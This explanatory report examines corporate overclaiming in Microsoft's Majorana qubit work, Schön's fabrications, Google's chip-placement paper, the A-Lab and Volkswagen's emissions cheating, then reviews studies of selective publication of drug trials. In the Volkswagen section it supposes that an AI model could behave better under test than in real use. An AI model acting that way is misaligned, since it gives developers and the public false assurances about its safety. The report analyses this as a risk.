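Legg also objected to what counts as a correct pass. In the simulations, a passing region is correct if even one of its pixels is topological. He calculated that 37.7% of all pixels in the detailed simulated scans met Microsoft's definition of topological, but only 0.9% met the strictest version of it. Microsoft replied that its definition was already stringent. By its count, only about 10% of the simulated settings were topological before the coarse scan removed the unpromising ones, and a correct pass also requires stable peaks and a gap.

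The definition matters because a false discovery rate depends on how common topological regions are. Suppose, for illustration, that the protocol passes half of all topological regions and 1% of the others. If 37% of regions are topological, about 3% of passes are false. If only 1% are topological, 66% of passes are false. If real wires contain no topological regions, every pass is false.

Microsoft acknowledges this dependence. Its 2023 paper gives the 8% figure on the condition that the simulated data come from the same probability distribution as data from real devices. The team checked the disorder in its wires with separate measurements, which makes the simulations more credible. But the protocol is meant to determine whether real wires contain the topological phase, so simulations cannot establish how common that phase is.

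### Three descriptions of Majorana 1

In February 2025 Microsoft announced Majorana 1, a chip that it said contained the first topological qubits. In a paper published in *Nature* at the same time, the company's researchers claimed much less. They had measured a signal that switched between two values, and they interpreted the switches as changes in a wire's parity, meaning whether it contained an even or odd number of electrons. Legg (2025) notes in *Comment on "Interferometric single-shot parity measurement in InAs-Al hybrid devices"* that the researchers acknowledged that an ordinary superconductor without Majorana states could also produce the effect.

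*Nature*'s editors stated more bluntly, in a note in the peer-review file, that the results were not evidence of Majorana states in these devices, and that they had published the work for a device design that might make later experiments possible. Meanwhile, the company promised in its publicity that practical quantum computing was "years not decades" away, as quoted in the University of St Andrews' *Critique published by Nature challenges Microsoft’s quantum computing claims* (2026).

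A physicist who read the paper would learn that Microsoft had a promising way to read out a wire, while someone who read only the announcement would think that Microsoft had built a new kind of qubit. This mismatch could arise without anyone misreporting a measurement. On the public evidence, Microsoft overclaimed, though it might have had better evidence that it had not yet released.

Chetan Nayak, who leads the company's quantum hardware work, presented some of it a month later at a large physics meeting in California. Science News' *Physicists are mostly unconvinced by Microsoft’s new topological quantum chip* explains that a qubit of this design needs two kinds of measurement. The *Nature* paper had covered the Z measurement, which reads the parity of one wire. The other kind, the X measurement, involves both of the qubit's wires. Nayak's plot of X measurements looked like random noise,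 but he said statistical analysis revealed two underlying values. Eun-Ah Kim, a Cornell physicist in the audience, said she could not see them in the plot and later questioned the analysis.

Some physicists were less negative than Legg, who called topological qubits a "fairytale" at the same meeting. Sankar Das Sarma of the University of Maryland found the Z measurements persuasive evidence for Majorana states, though he added that "people of goodwill could disagree". Kartiek Agarwal of Argonne National Laboratory considered the gap protocol sound and saw many positive signs, but he thought it premature to call the device a qubit and said it could not be used as one in its present state.

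### Legg's critique in *Nature* and Microsoft's reply

Legg submitted a formal critique of the paper to *Nature* in March 2025. The journal published it with Microsoft's reply in June 2026.

In the experiment, Microsoft connected a wire to a quantum dot, a tiny island of electrons, so that the two formed a loop. The team measured the dot's capacitance, or how readily charge moves on and off it. The capacitance jumped between two values, and the size of the jump rose and fell regularly as the team changed the magnetic flux through the loop. Signals that jump between two values are common in small electronic devices. Interpreting these jumps as changes in the wire's parity requires assuming that the wire has a superconducting gap, because otherwise stray electrons could easily change the parity. Legg argued in *On the robustness of topological gap detection via transport* that Microsoft's own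 data gave no good reason to assume this.

He first showed that the protocol gave contradictory results for the region where Microsoft had taken its measurements. Gates called cutters control how easily electrons pass between the wire and its contacts. In one measurement, the protocol found a gap with one cutter setting. With another setting, it classified the same region as gapless. The paper included only the first of these results.

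Microsoft replied in print that the protocol "served solely as a practical tuning tool" for finding promising settings. Such a tool will sometimes be wrong, and the company says its conclusions rest on the capacitance signal instead. It argues that the clear signal is itself evidence of a gap, because in a gapless wire many electron states would contribute to the capacitance with random phases and wash out the signal. Legg answers that this reverses the order of the original argument, which used the protocol to establish the gap before interpreting the signal.

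The reversal is awkward for Microsoft, but it does not make the new argument wrong. A signal can be good evidence of a gap even if nobody originally used it that way. How strong the evidence is depends on whether Microsoft's model covers all the plausible alternatives. Legg suggests quantum dots that form by accident in the wire as one alternative, but he has not shown that they would reproduce the signal.

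He also found an error in the code. To separate out the part of the conductance that it uses, the protocol pairs each measurement at a positive voltage with the one at the matching negative voltage:

A(V) = [G(V) − G(−V)] / 2

Here G is the nonlocal conductance at voltage V. The code paired measurements by their position in a list. In one device the list ran from −66.18 to +63.64 microvolts, with one more negative entry than positive, so the code paired the wrong measurements. When Legg removed the extra entry for another device, device B, several new regions passed. Some were larger than the one in which Microsoft had measured the parity.

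Microsoft accepted that the bug was real but called it minor. Fixing it changed the calculated gap by less than 5 microelectronvolts (µeV) in more than 96% of pixels, and the region used for the parity measurement still had a gap. The company uploaded corrected maps. But even a small change can matter when a value is close to a threshold, as Microsoft Quantum had acknowledged in 2025 when it confirmed that the correction made a new passing area appear in device B.

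The missing regions matter because the referees had raised them. One asked whether there were other regions "where things didn't work out" even though the protocol suggested they should have. Microsoft replied that, for each measurement, no other region had passed "within the explored gate voltage and magnetic field range". But device B had another passing region even before Legg corrected the pairing error. The plotting code was set to highlight only the largest region.

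Microsoft maintains that its answer was accurate because by the "explored" range it meant the settings at which it had measured parity. For device B, that was a single magnetic field, 2.0 tesla. On this reading the sentence is true, but it does not answer the referee's question about what happened elsewhere. Checking for the parity signal in the other passing regions would have either strengthened Microsoft's interpretation or given the referees a reason to doubt it. Microsoft says that testing every region was beyond the scope of the paper.

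The team also repeated the measurement in the same device and in a second one. The signal disappeared when they lowered the magnetic field, cut the loop or injected extra electrons into the wire. Legg's critique does not address these checks, which rule out some simple kinds of noise.

His last objection concerns the conductance measurements behind the protocol's maps. The paper and its supplement contained only the maps, though Microsoft had posted the underlying data online. Legg plotted them and saw substantial conductance at low voltages, where a clean gap should leave very little. He also saw asymmetries and some negative conductance, which can indicate accidental quantum dots. Microsoft had told the referees it had not detected such dots.

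Microsoft says these patterns have other explanations: a single electron state strongly connected to the contact can produce a broad band of conductance that looks like many states, and negative conductance does not require a quantum dot. Legg counters that the protocol was designed for weak connections, so the first explanation would mean that Microsoft had used it outside its intended conditions. Microsoft says that it chose an intermediate connection to get a stronger signal, and that readings with weaker connections showed less conductance inside the gap.

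Frolov thinks the exchange leaves the paper with "no scientific value" and that *Nature* will probably need to retract it, according to Scientific American's *Top quantum computer expert claims Microsoft’s ‘topological qubit’ doesn’t hold up*. The published arguments do not go that far. Legg has seriously weakened the case that the protocol found a gap, and he has shown that the referees received incomplete information. He has not explained the capacitance signal. But even if Microsoft is right about the gap, ordinary superconductors have one too, so it would not settle whether the wire contains Majorana states.

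### Majorana 2 and later work

Microsoft announced a second chip, Majorana 2, three weeks before *Nature* published the exchange. Howlett (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s upgraded Majorana quantum computing chip fizzles with physicists* that the company now aims to demonstrate "scalable, practical quantum computing" by 2029.

The headline *Microsoft's latest quantum chip is 1,000 times more reliable than its predecessor* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) is the easiest version of the claim to repeat, but the underlying measurement is narrower. *20 Second Parity Lifetime in an InAs-Pb Tetron Device* (Microsoft Quantum, 2026) reports replacing the aluminium in the device with lead, which has a larger superconducting gap. The topological gap, as the protocol measures it, rose from about 30 to 70 µeV. The parity of one wire typically lasted about 20 seconds before switching, compared with 1 to 12 milliseconds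 in the aluminium devices.

The 20 seconds is a Z lifetime, so this improvement of more than a thousandfold is in only one of the two properties a qubit needs. In the aluminium device, the X lifetime was about 10 microseconds, and a qubit is no more stable than its weaker property. Afifi-Sabet's summary describes the 20 seconds as how long the chip can sustain quantum coherence, which is a much stronger claim.

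Even the 10 microseconds may overstate how long the qubit lasts when it isn't being measured. Laubscher, Sau and Das Sarma (2026), in *Measurement-induced enhancement of the X-parity lifetime in a Majorana tetron*, modelled the effect of connecting the quantum dot that reads the qubit. The connection creates an energy difference between the two X states, which makes it harder for slow electrical noise to flip one into the other, so measuring can lengthen the lifetime. With plausible amounts of noise, a qubit could appear to last for microseconds during measurement but stay coherent for only tens of nanoseconds when left alone.

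This theoretical result depends on how much noise real devices have. It also assumes that Majorana states are present, so it is not an argument against their existence. Das Sarma, who co-wrote the paper, was among the physicists who had found Microsoft's Z measurements persuasive.

Microsoft still used the gap protocol to tune the new devices. In the preprint, the team wrote that the protocol "identifies the topological phase with high fidelity", and it included a map from the protocol as evidence of a better topological phase. Later that month, in its reply to Legg, the company played down the protocol as just a tuning tool, which is hard to reconcile with the preprint. A test used as evidence for a topological phase has to meet a higher standard than a tuning tool, which can be useful even if it is often wrong.

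### DARPA's confidential review

Microsoft also points to a review by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, whose Quantum Benchmarking Initiative assesses companies' plans for building useful quantum computers. Nayak told Scientific American that DARPA had moved Microsoft into the programme's final phase after a team of experts independently evaluated its public and proprietary results.

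This should count for something, because the reviewers saw evidence that Legg and Frolov have not seen, and DARPA has less reason than Microsoft to want a favourable answer. But outsiders cannot read the reviewers' reasons. The reviewers may have concluded that Microsoft has Majorana states, or only that its plan deserved further testing. The second conclusion would be little evidence that the 2025 paper was right, and Nayak's statement does not indicate which one they reached.

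Because the data were public, Legg could rerun Microsoft's code without its permission and point to the exact line that paired the wrong measurements. Microsoft could then calculate how much the error mattered, and anyone else can repeat both calculations. A DARPA reviewer might have found the same bug and persuaded Microsoft to fix it, but other physicists would not have known that their own copies of the code were wrong. Confidential evaluations of AI models likewise leave outsiders unaware of the problems that evaluators find.

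Public data have limits too, because Legg could examine only what Microsoft chose to post. The Copenhagen panel had the advantages of both approaches because it examined the unpublished devices and then published its reasons. Frolov and Mourik could therefore use its findings to argue against its conclusion.

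## Case reports from other companies and what drove the overclaiming

The Majorana cases all come from one small field, and several people appear in more than one of them. Four cases from other fields make it easier to tell which problems are specific to that one. They range from a chemistry paper that used the word "novel" too loosely to a carmaker that cheated on emissions tests for years.

### Jan Hendrik Schön at Bell Labs

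Schön worked at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telecoms company Lucent, and published one apparent breakthrough after another in physics and electronics. He reported, for example, that a plastic called polythiophene could become a superconductor.

According to Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct*, managers at Lucent's Bell Labs heard about problems with a physicist's work in autumn 2001 but attributed them to sloppiness and poor record-keeping. The following spring they learned that some of his figures looked suspiciously alike. In late May 2002 they appointed a five-person committee chaired by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford University. Three members came from universities, one from Bell Labs and one from a Lucent spin-off.

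*Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) found that Schön had made and measured almost all the devices alone. The committee could not check his results directly because no working devices were left and he had deleted nearly all his raw data, reportedly because his computer lacked memory. But electronic drafts of his papers still contained the processed numbers behind the graphs. When the committee compared these numbers, it found that whole data sets, single curves and parts of curves reappeared as results for different materials. Some of what he presented as data came from mathematical functions. In the polythiophene work, identical curves appeared several times in one figure, which the committee considered impossible for real measurements.

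Schön admitted many of the substitutions. He said he could have swapped whole data sets by honest mistake, and that he had altered other curves to give a more convincing picture of behaviour he had really observed. The committee thought so many mistakes showed at least "reckless disregard for the sanctity of data", and it counted the altered curves as misconduct. It found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations it examined. Another six were troubling but not conclusive, and two had no clear connection to a publication.

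The disputed papers had 20 co-authors, none of whom had witnessed any of the most significant results. The committee cleared them all of misconduct, then asked whether they had taken enough responsibility for the work. It found no accepted standard for judging this. Because collaboration requires trust, the committee rejected the view that every co-author is responsible for the whole paper, and said that seniority, expertise and degree of participation all matter. It judged that the co-authors had mostly met their responsibilities but left one case open. *Co-authors should play greater role in ensuring validity of research* (Farrar, 2002) identifies that co-author as Bertram Batlogg, one of Schön's three main collaborators. Twenty years later, the Dutch integrity body was stricter and held Kouwenhoven fully responsible for the Delft paper.

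The journals retracted Schön's papers soon after the committee reported. EBSCO lists eight retractions in *Science* in October 2002, six in the *Physical Review* journals in December, four in *Applied Physics Letters* in February 2003 and seven in *Nature* in March. *Nature* took about three years to retract the 2018 Majorana paper. Schön's case was easier because nobody had to interpret the physics to see that one curve could not represent two materials.

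### Google's chip-design paper

Computer chip designers have to decide where to place large blocks such as memory arrays, and a bad layout can make the chip slower and more power-hungry. In June 2021 Google researchers reported in *Nature* that their AI system could, in under six hours, produce layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". They also reported that it beat older automated methods, including simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that tries random changes and usually keeps the good ones, but sometimes accepts a bad one to avoid getting stuck.

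Google's system places the blocks one at a time and learns from a score that it receives at the end. The score only estimates how good the finished chip would be, so researchers call it the proxy cost, and lower is better:

proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

Some of the earliest objections came from inside Google. A 2022 study done there claimed that a properly built version of simulated annealing beat the AI system. Satrajit Chatterjee, a former senior researcher and manager, sued the company that May. In the *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023), he says he lost his job for blowing the whistle on fraudulent claims about the method. These are one party's allegations, not findings.

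Markov (2023), a specialist in chip layout, compared the internal study with one by university researchers. He concluded that Google's system performed worse than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software. He also wrote that Google had rejected internal allegations of fraud before it published the paper.

In September 2023 *Nature* added a note warning readers that the paper's performance claims were in question. The expert who had written a commentary on the paper for the journal retracted the commentary. A year later *Nature* removed the warning, and the authors published an addendum clarifying their methods.

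Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), in *That Chip Has Sailed*, defended the system, which Google now calls AlphaChip. They objected that the university researchers had skipped pre-training, in which the system practises on other chips first, and had used too little computing power, older chip technology and some training runs that might not have finished. Their strongest evidence is that Google uses the system. *That Chip Has Sailed* reports that AlphaChip contributed to three further generations of TPU, Google's own AI processor, and that in each generation it laid out more of the blocks and beat human experts by a wider margin.

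To answer these objections, the university researchers repeated their comparison in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), which they were still revising in late 2025. They started from a pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024, doubled the recommended amount of training, and added chips in newer technology. They still used fewer machines than Google had, but they cite Google's own publications to argue that this makes training slower, not worse. On the one test chip that Google has made public, the AI system scored 0.761 in their run, where lower is better. Google's own reference score is 0.787, so they had probably set the system up properly. Simulated annealing did slightly better than both, scoring 0.750.

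The main comparison covered three chip designs, each in three manufacturing technologies. Simulated annealing had the best proxy cost in six of the nine cases, and versions of Google's system did in the other three. In the finished layouts, simulated annealing produced shorter wiring than the pre-trained AI system in seven cases, but the AI system did better in six cases on a measure of how far signals miss their deadlines. On the two larger designs, human experts beat the AI system in five of six cases. For one of these designs, the AI system used about 21,500 CPU-hours and simulated annealing about 900.

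Cheng and colleagues also tested how well the proxy cost predicts the quality of the finished chip. Among 30 good layouts of one design, its rank correlation with the length of the final wiring was 0.40, where 1 would be perfect, and its correlations with two timing measures were below 0.1. The choice of measure can therefore determine which method looks better. Google's researchers point out in *That Chip Has Sailed* that even a "hamstrung" version of their method outperformed RePlAce, an older academic program. In the updated results, the pre-trained AI system beats RePlAce on proxy cost in all nine cases, but RePlAce produces shorter wiring in six of them.

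The dispute was still open going into 2026. Cheng and colleagues reported that, as of November 2025, Google had not fully released the data and code behind the *Nature* paper. Their own tests excluded a newer option that combines the AI system with another layout program, because they wanted to test the original claim. Outsiders therefore have good evidence that the published method does not generally beat older software on chips they can test, but they cannot check how well it works on Google's own chips.

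Google's continued use of the system is some evidence that it works, because engineers have little reason to keep a tool that makes their chips worse. But the reported margins compare it with human experts, so they don't show whether simulated annealing or commercial software would have done as well with far less computing power.

### The A-Lab's new materials

The A-Lab is a robotic chemistry laboratory at the US Department of Energy's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, so this is only partly a corporate case. Google DeepMind supplied some of the predictions used to choose the targets, and its researchers were among the paper's authors. In April 2023, seven months before the paper came out, Berkeley Lab's *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future* (2023) promoted the A-Lab as able to process 50 to 100 times as many samples as a human.

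*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a lab where software proposes a recipe and robots mix the powders, heat them and aim X-rays at the product. A crystal scatters X-rays in a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. More software compares this pattern with the one predicted for the target and counts the attempt as a success if the target seems to make up more than half of the product. In the original abstract, Szymanski and colleagues reported making "41 novel compounds from a set of 58 targets" in 17 days.

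Chemistry World reports that Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon pointed out "very serious problems" on X. Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then asked him to work with her on a fuller analysis. In March 2024 they and their co-authors published their conclusion that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the 36 compounds that the paper classed as full successes. The most common problem was that, for 24 of them, they found no evidence that the atoms were ordered as predicted. The database behind the predictions gives every atom a fixed place, but in real crystals two metals often share the same set of places at random. Chemists had already made many of these disordered versions. In 18 cases the calculated pattern fitted the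 measurements very poorly, in eight the original team had replaced the predicted structure, and three compounds were already in the standard database. Several compounds had more than one of these problems, and only one had none.

They reasoned this way about Mg₃NiO₄, a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen. If the magnesium and nickel atoms had been in the predicted order, the X-ray pattern would have had an extra peak near 21 degrees, but it had none. The size of the crystal's repeating unit also fitted a random mixture. It is 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide, and mixtures fall roughly on a straight line between the two. The A-Lab's value was 4.203, which corresponds to about three-quarters magnesium, the proportion in the recipe. Chemists have studied such mixtures for many years. Five other "novel" compounds were relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment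 that the ancient Egyptians used.

Leeman and colleagues blame a strategy of looking only for confirmation. The A-Lab checked whether the predicted compound could explain the pattern, but not whether known compounds could explain it equally well. The Delft physicists had made a similar mistake with their plateaus. The critics acknowledge that their own fits are not definitive either, because they had to reconstruct the measurements from published plots.

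*Nature* published a correction more than two years after the paper. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) write that the novelty claims "were subject to misinterpretation" and that they had meant the compounds were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed "novel" from the title, dropped one compound that had mistakenly been in the training data, and reanalysed the other 40 by hand. They say the reanalysis, which reviewers checked, confirmed 36 successes and left four inconclusive. These changes lowered the success rate from 71% to 63%.

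The authors also defend counting disordered versions as successes, because standard calculations cannot represent a place that two kinds of atom share. That is a reasonable way to score a robot that is trying to follow predictions, but it lets the robot succeed by making something chemists already knew, so many of the 36 successes are compatible with the critics' conclusion. The two sides still disagree about compounds that the critics think the A-Lab misidentified altogether. A reader of the original abstract would have had no reason to take "novel" to mean new to the software. In the copy of the corrected paper on PubMed Central, a one-sentence summary still credits the A-Lab with 41 novel compounds.

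### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's case is unusually well documented because the company pleaded guilty and accepted a detailed statement of facts as true in its plea agreement with the US Department of Justice.

In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the American market. Stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful pollutants, were about to take effect, and the project's supervisors realised that they could not meet them with a car that enough people would buy. US regulators test cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds, and the engineers wrote software that recognised this schedule. During a test, the car cleaned its exhaust well enough to pass, but on the road it reduced the cleaning and emitted up to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

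Some engineers took their objections that year to the head of engine development, who told them to continue and, in effect, not to get caught. Around 2012 some customers' cars began to break down, and engineers suspected that the software was leaving the cars in test mode on the road. They changed the software to check whether the steering wheel was turning, which it does not do when a car is tested on rollers. Volkswagen told regulators and customers that the update improved the cars.

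Independent road tests exposed the scheme. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned them from engineers at West Virginia University. In two of the three cars tested, nitrogen oxide emissions reached about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. For more than a year, they gave California's regulator false explanations, such as blaming driving patterns, while the regulator asked increasingly specific questions and ran its own tests.

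Eventually the regulators threatened not to certify the next year's cars. Volkswagen supervisors approved a script that would have continued the concealment at a meeting in August 2015, but one employee disobeyed and revealed that the cars treated their exhaust differently in tests. The company admitted the cheating two weeks later, but did not disclose that a larger engine from its subsidiary Audi also had forbidden software. Audi employees had told California's regulator in March 2015 that this engine did not have the same problem, and the regulator approved it the next day. On 2 November Volkswagen publicly denied that the engine had any forbidden software, but Audi conceded later that month that it did.

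The scheme covered about 590,000 cars in the United States, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The company paid $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil ones.

This case bears more directly on safety assurances than the disputed discoveries do, because it concerned how a product behaves in use. The laboratory readings were correct, but the inference from them to how the cars behaved on the road was wrong. Safety assurances depend on the same kind of inference. Neither publishing all the raw test data nor repeating the test would have exposed the problem, because the cars would have passed again. The open-data rules that QuTech adopted after the Delft affair address a different failure.

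The harm also fell on different people. A false claim about Majorana states mainly wastes other researchers' time and money. Volkswagen's false claim exposed the public to pollution, including people who had never bought one of its cars.

An AI developer similarly tests a model under particular conditions and then makes a claim about how it will behave with millions of users. If the model behaves better in tests than in use, the developer can report every test result honestly and still give a false assurance. This can happen without anyone writing cheating software, since training might reward good behaviour on requests that happen to resemble the test. The Volkswagen case is not evidence that AI developers have this problem, but it shows that detecting it requires someone to measure the product in realistic use, in a way that the product cannot recognise as a test.

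AI assurances are harder to check than carmakers' emissions claims, because regulators designed the emissions test and could keep a car off the market, whereas AI developers design many of their own tests.

### Comparing the causes

The table below covers six conditions that people commonly blame for overclaiming. "Inquiry" means an official investigation documented the condition. "Admitted" means Volkswagen accepted it in the plea agreement. "On record" means public documents or the researchers' own statements show the condition existed, but no inquiry established that it caused the overclaiming. "Critics" means the evidence comes from critics' analysis or allegations. A dash means there is no good evidence either way.

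| Condition | Majorana (Delft, 2018) | Schön | Google chip design | A-Lab | Volkswagen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result expected in advance | Inquiry | – | – | Critics | Does not apply |
| Money or reputation at stake | On record | On record | Critics | – | Admitted |
| Race for priority | On record | – | – | – | – |
| Publicity ahead of the evidence | On record | – | – | On record | Admitted |
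| Missing or withheld data or code | Inquiry | Inquiry | Critics | Critics | Admitted |
| Claimant controlled the test | Inquiry | Inquiry | Critics | On record | No |

Only the Volkswagen record directly ties the decision to mislead to money, the most obvious explanation. Selling diesel cars in America was an important strategic goal, and the supervisors knew they would not get certificates without the software. At Audi, the cheating also allowed a smaller tank for exhaust-cleaning fluid. A larger tank would have taken up boot space and made the cars harder to sell.

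There is much less evidence about motive in the scientific cases. Microsoft paid for most of Kouwenhoven's research, and Bell Labs withdrew about half a dozen patent applications after the Schön report, according to EBSCO. Both companies had something to gain, but this does not show that money influenced anyone's choice of data. The investigators in Delft and at Bell Labs concentrated on how the researchers had handled their data. Prosecutors in the Volkswagen case could also draw on emails and accounts of meetings, so the difference in evidence may partly reflect where people looked.

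Expecting a result can mislead researchers who have no wish to deceive. The experts who examined the Delft data described step by step how this happened, and critics gave a similar account of the A-Lab. Schön told investigators he had observed the behaviour shown in his altered curves. If that was true, his confidence in the answer helped him justify fabrication, but nobody could check his claim. Volkswagen's supervisors, by contrast, knew from the start that the cars did not meet the standards.

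The evidence that a race drove the overclaiming is the weakest, and rests mainly on the Delft committee's advice about international competition. Publicity is better documented. Besides the hype that Kouwenhoven described, Berkeley Lab had promoted its robots before their results came out, and a Volkswagen supervisor was promoting the cars as "green diesel" in November 2007, before they went on sale. Such publicity makes it more embarrassing to back down, but no inquiry has shown that it changed a result.

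Control over the test took different forms. The Delft team chose where to look for plateaus, Schön worked without witnesses, the A-Lab team set its own standards for novelty and success, and Microsoft designed its own gap protocol. Volkswagen did not control its test, but it could cheat because it knew exactly what the test would be.

### How the problems came to light

People inside the organisation raised concerns early in three of the four cases other than the Majorana work. Managers at Bell Labs knew of problems months before they ordered an inquiry, and Volkswagen engineers objected nine years before the company confessed. At Google, according to Markov, the internal allegations came before publication, though Google stands by the work. These warnings did not stop the claims, so a company's review of its own research offers limited reassurance.

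To check the claims, outsiders needed evidence that the claimant did not fully control. At Bell Labs they used the repetition in the published figures, and for the A-Lab they used the plots in the paper's supplementary pages. Cheng and colleagues had part of Google's code and rewrote the missing pieces. In the Delft case, Frolov and Mourik needed the raw data, which the authors gave them. The West Virginia engineers needed only Volkswagen cars, so the company could not prevent the measurement by refusing to cooperate.

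Finding a problem did not guarantee a quick correction. Volkswagen held out for about a year and a half after the road tests and gave in only when regulators threatened its sales. The A-Lab's critics went public soon after the paper appeared, but the correction took more than two years. Five years after its paper, Google has still not withdrawn its main claim.

### What cases chosen for failure cannot show

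People picked these cases because something seemed to have gone wrong, so the cases cannot show how common overclaiming is. They are also poor evidence about what causes it. Missing or withheld data is the only condition in the table that appears in all five cases, but that could be a coincidence. If 80% of all corporate research projects withheld some data or code, regardless of whether their claims were sound, five projects chosen at random would all do so about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Testing whether secrecy makes overclaiming more likely would require knowing how common secrecy is among companies whose claims held up, but nobody investigates those companies.

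Known cases also over-represent the kinds of overclaiming that people can detect. Schön reused the same curves, and the committee would have lost much of its best evidence if he had invented new random noise for each graph. Volkswagen was caught because an outside group happened to measure cars on the road, and a company whose product nobody measures in use would not appear on a list like this one. The true rate of overclaiming could therefore be higher than one would estimate from the number of scandals. It could also be low, because the few memorable cases may be rare exceptions among a very large number of corporate claims. To find out, researchers need to sample claims without knowing how they turned out.

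## Statistical studies and field experiments on company-reported results

Before starting a trial to support a drug's approval in the United States, a company must register the trial with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the country's drug regulator. The FDA therefore learns about failures as well as successes, and researchers can compare its files with the results published in journals.

### Antidepressant trials in the FDA's files

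Before each trial, the company sets out in a protocol how it will measure and analyse the main outcome. Afterwards, it must report the results of that analysis and hand over raw data, which FDA statisticians use to run their own checks. This makes it hard to hide a failed trial from the regulator or to substitute a more flattering outcome.

*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) used these files to trace 74 trials of 12 antidepressants that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2004. The trials compared the drugs with placebos and involved 12,564 patients. For each trial, the researchers looked for a matching journal article and contacted the manufacturer if they found none.

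| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Journals published 51 of the 74 trials, and 48 of those (94%) appeared positive. The FDA considered only 38 of the 74 (51%) positive. Of the 48 positive articles, 11 described trials that had missed their main outcome. These 11 presented some other result as if it had been the main one, and nine of them left out the planned result altogether.

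To measure how much this exaggerated the drugs' benefits, Turner and colleagues calculated an effect size:

g = (average result on the drug − average result on placebo) / standard deviation

The overall effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journal articles, which is 32% higher. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The articles overstated the effect of each of the 12 drugs, by between 11% and 69%, but every drug still outperformed placebo in the FDA's data.

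The study covers only company trials, so it cannot show whether universities would have behaved better. It also cannot show whether the companies held back the missing trials or the journals rejected them. Because the researchers ignored articles that combined several trials, they probably counted a few trials as unpublished that had appeared in some form.

### Newer antidepressants

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The companies had run 30 trials with 13,747 patients, and again half of the trials were positive. Journals published all 15 positive trials as positive. They published seven of the other 15 (47%) as not positive, compared with 11% for the older drugs.

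Six of the remaining eight trials were never published. The other two appeared in a single article, which combined them, handled patients who dropped out differently from the way planned, and reported a positive result. When Turner and colleagues combined the two trials using the planned method, the effect was only 0.10 and could easily have been due to chance.

The exaggeration was half as large as before, with an effect of 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's data. It disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, but this is a lenient test because the FDA approves doses that did well in trials. All the selective reporting involved two of the four drugs, and one of them, vilazodone, accounted for five of the six missing trials. With so few drugs, one company's decisions can change the average considerably.

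Between the two groups of drugs, leading medical journals began requiring companies to register trials in advance, and a 2007 US law required them to register many trials publicly and post the results. Turner and colleagues think these rules played a major part in the improvement, but that lawsuits and bad publicity about antidepressants might have produced much of it anyway.

### Who paid for the trial

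Unlike these two studies, Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) compares companies with other researchers. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, combined 75 papers that had each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the total number of trials in those papers at more than 8,000.

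Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). For example, if 60% of independent studies found that a type of drug worked, about 76% of sponsored ones would. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often, although only six papers had examined this. The data on side effects were too limited to support a useful conclusion.

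Reviewers typically judge a study's quality by checking whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, whether too many patients dropped out and whether anyone knew who was getting the real drug. The sponsored studies did as well as the others on most of these measures and better on the last one.

These checks mainly concern how researchers carried out a trial. A company can also influence the result beforehand, by choosing the question or a weak competitor, and afterwards, by not publishing. Reviewers also look for selective reporting of outcomes, and Cochrane found no difference there either, but selective reporting is hard to spot from an article alone. In the 2008 antidepressant study, few articles identified which outcome was supposed to be the main one.

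*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) tested a possible innocent explanation for the gap, that companies pay for trials of better drugs. It examined trials that compared the same psychiatric drugs but had different funders. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. Effexor did better in only one of the three trials with other funding.

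Across the drugs studied, a drug appeared 49% more effective in trials involving its manufacturer than in trials that tested it against the same competitors without the manufacturer's involvement. Most of this gap disappeared once Oostrom added unpublished trials. Sponsored and unsponsored trials had similar lengths, doses and patients, so observable differences in design explained little of the gap. The gap was also smaller for trials that companies had registered in advance, though attitudes to openness were changing at the same time and may have contributed.

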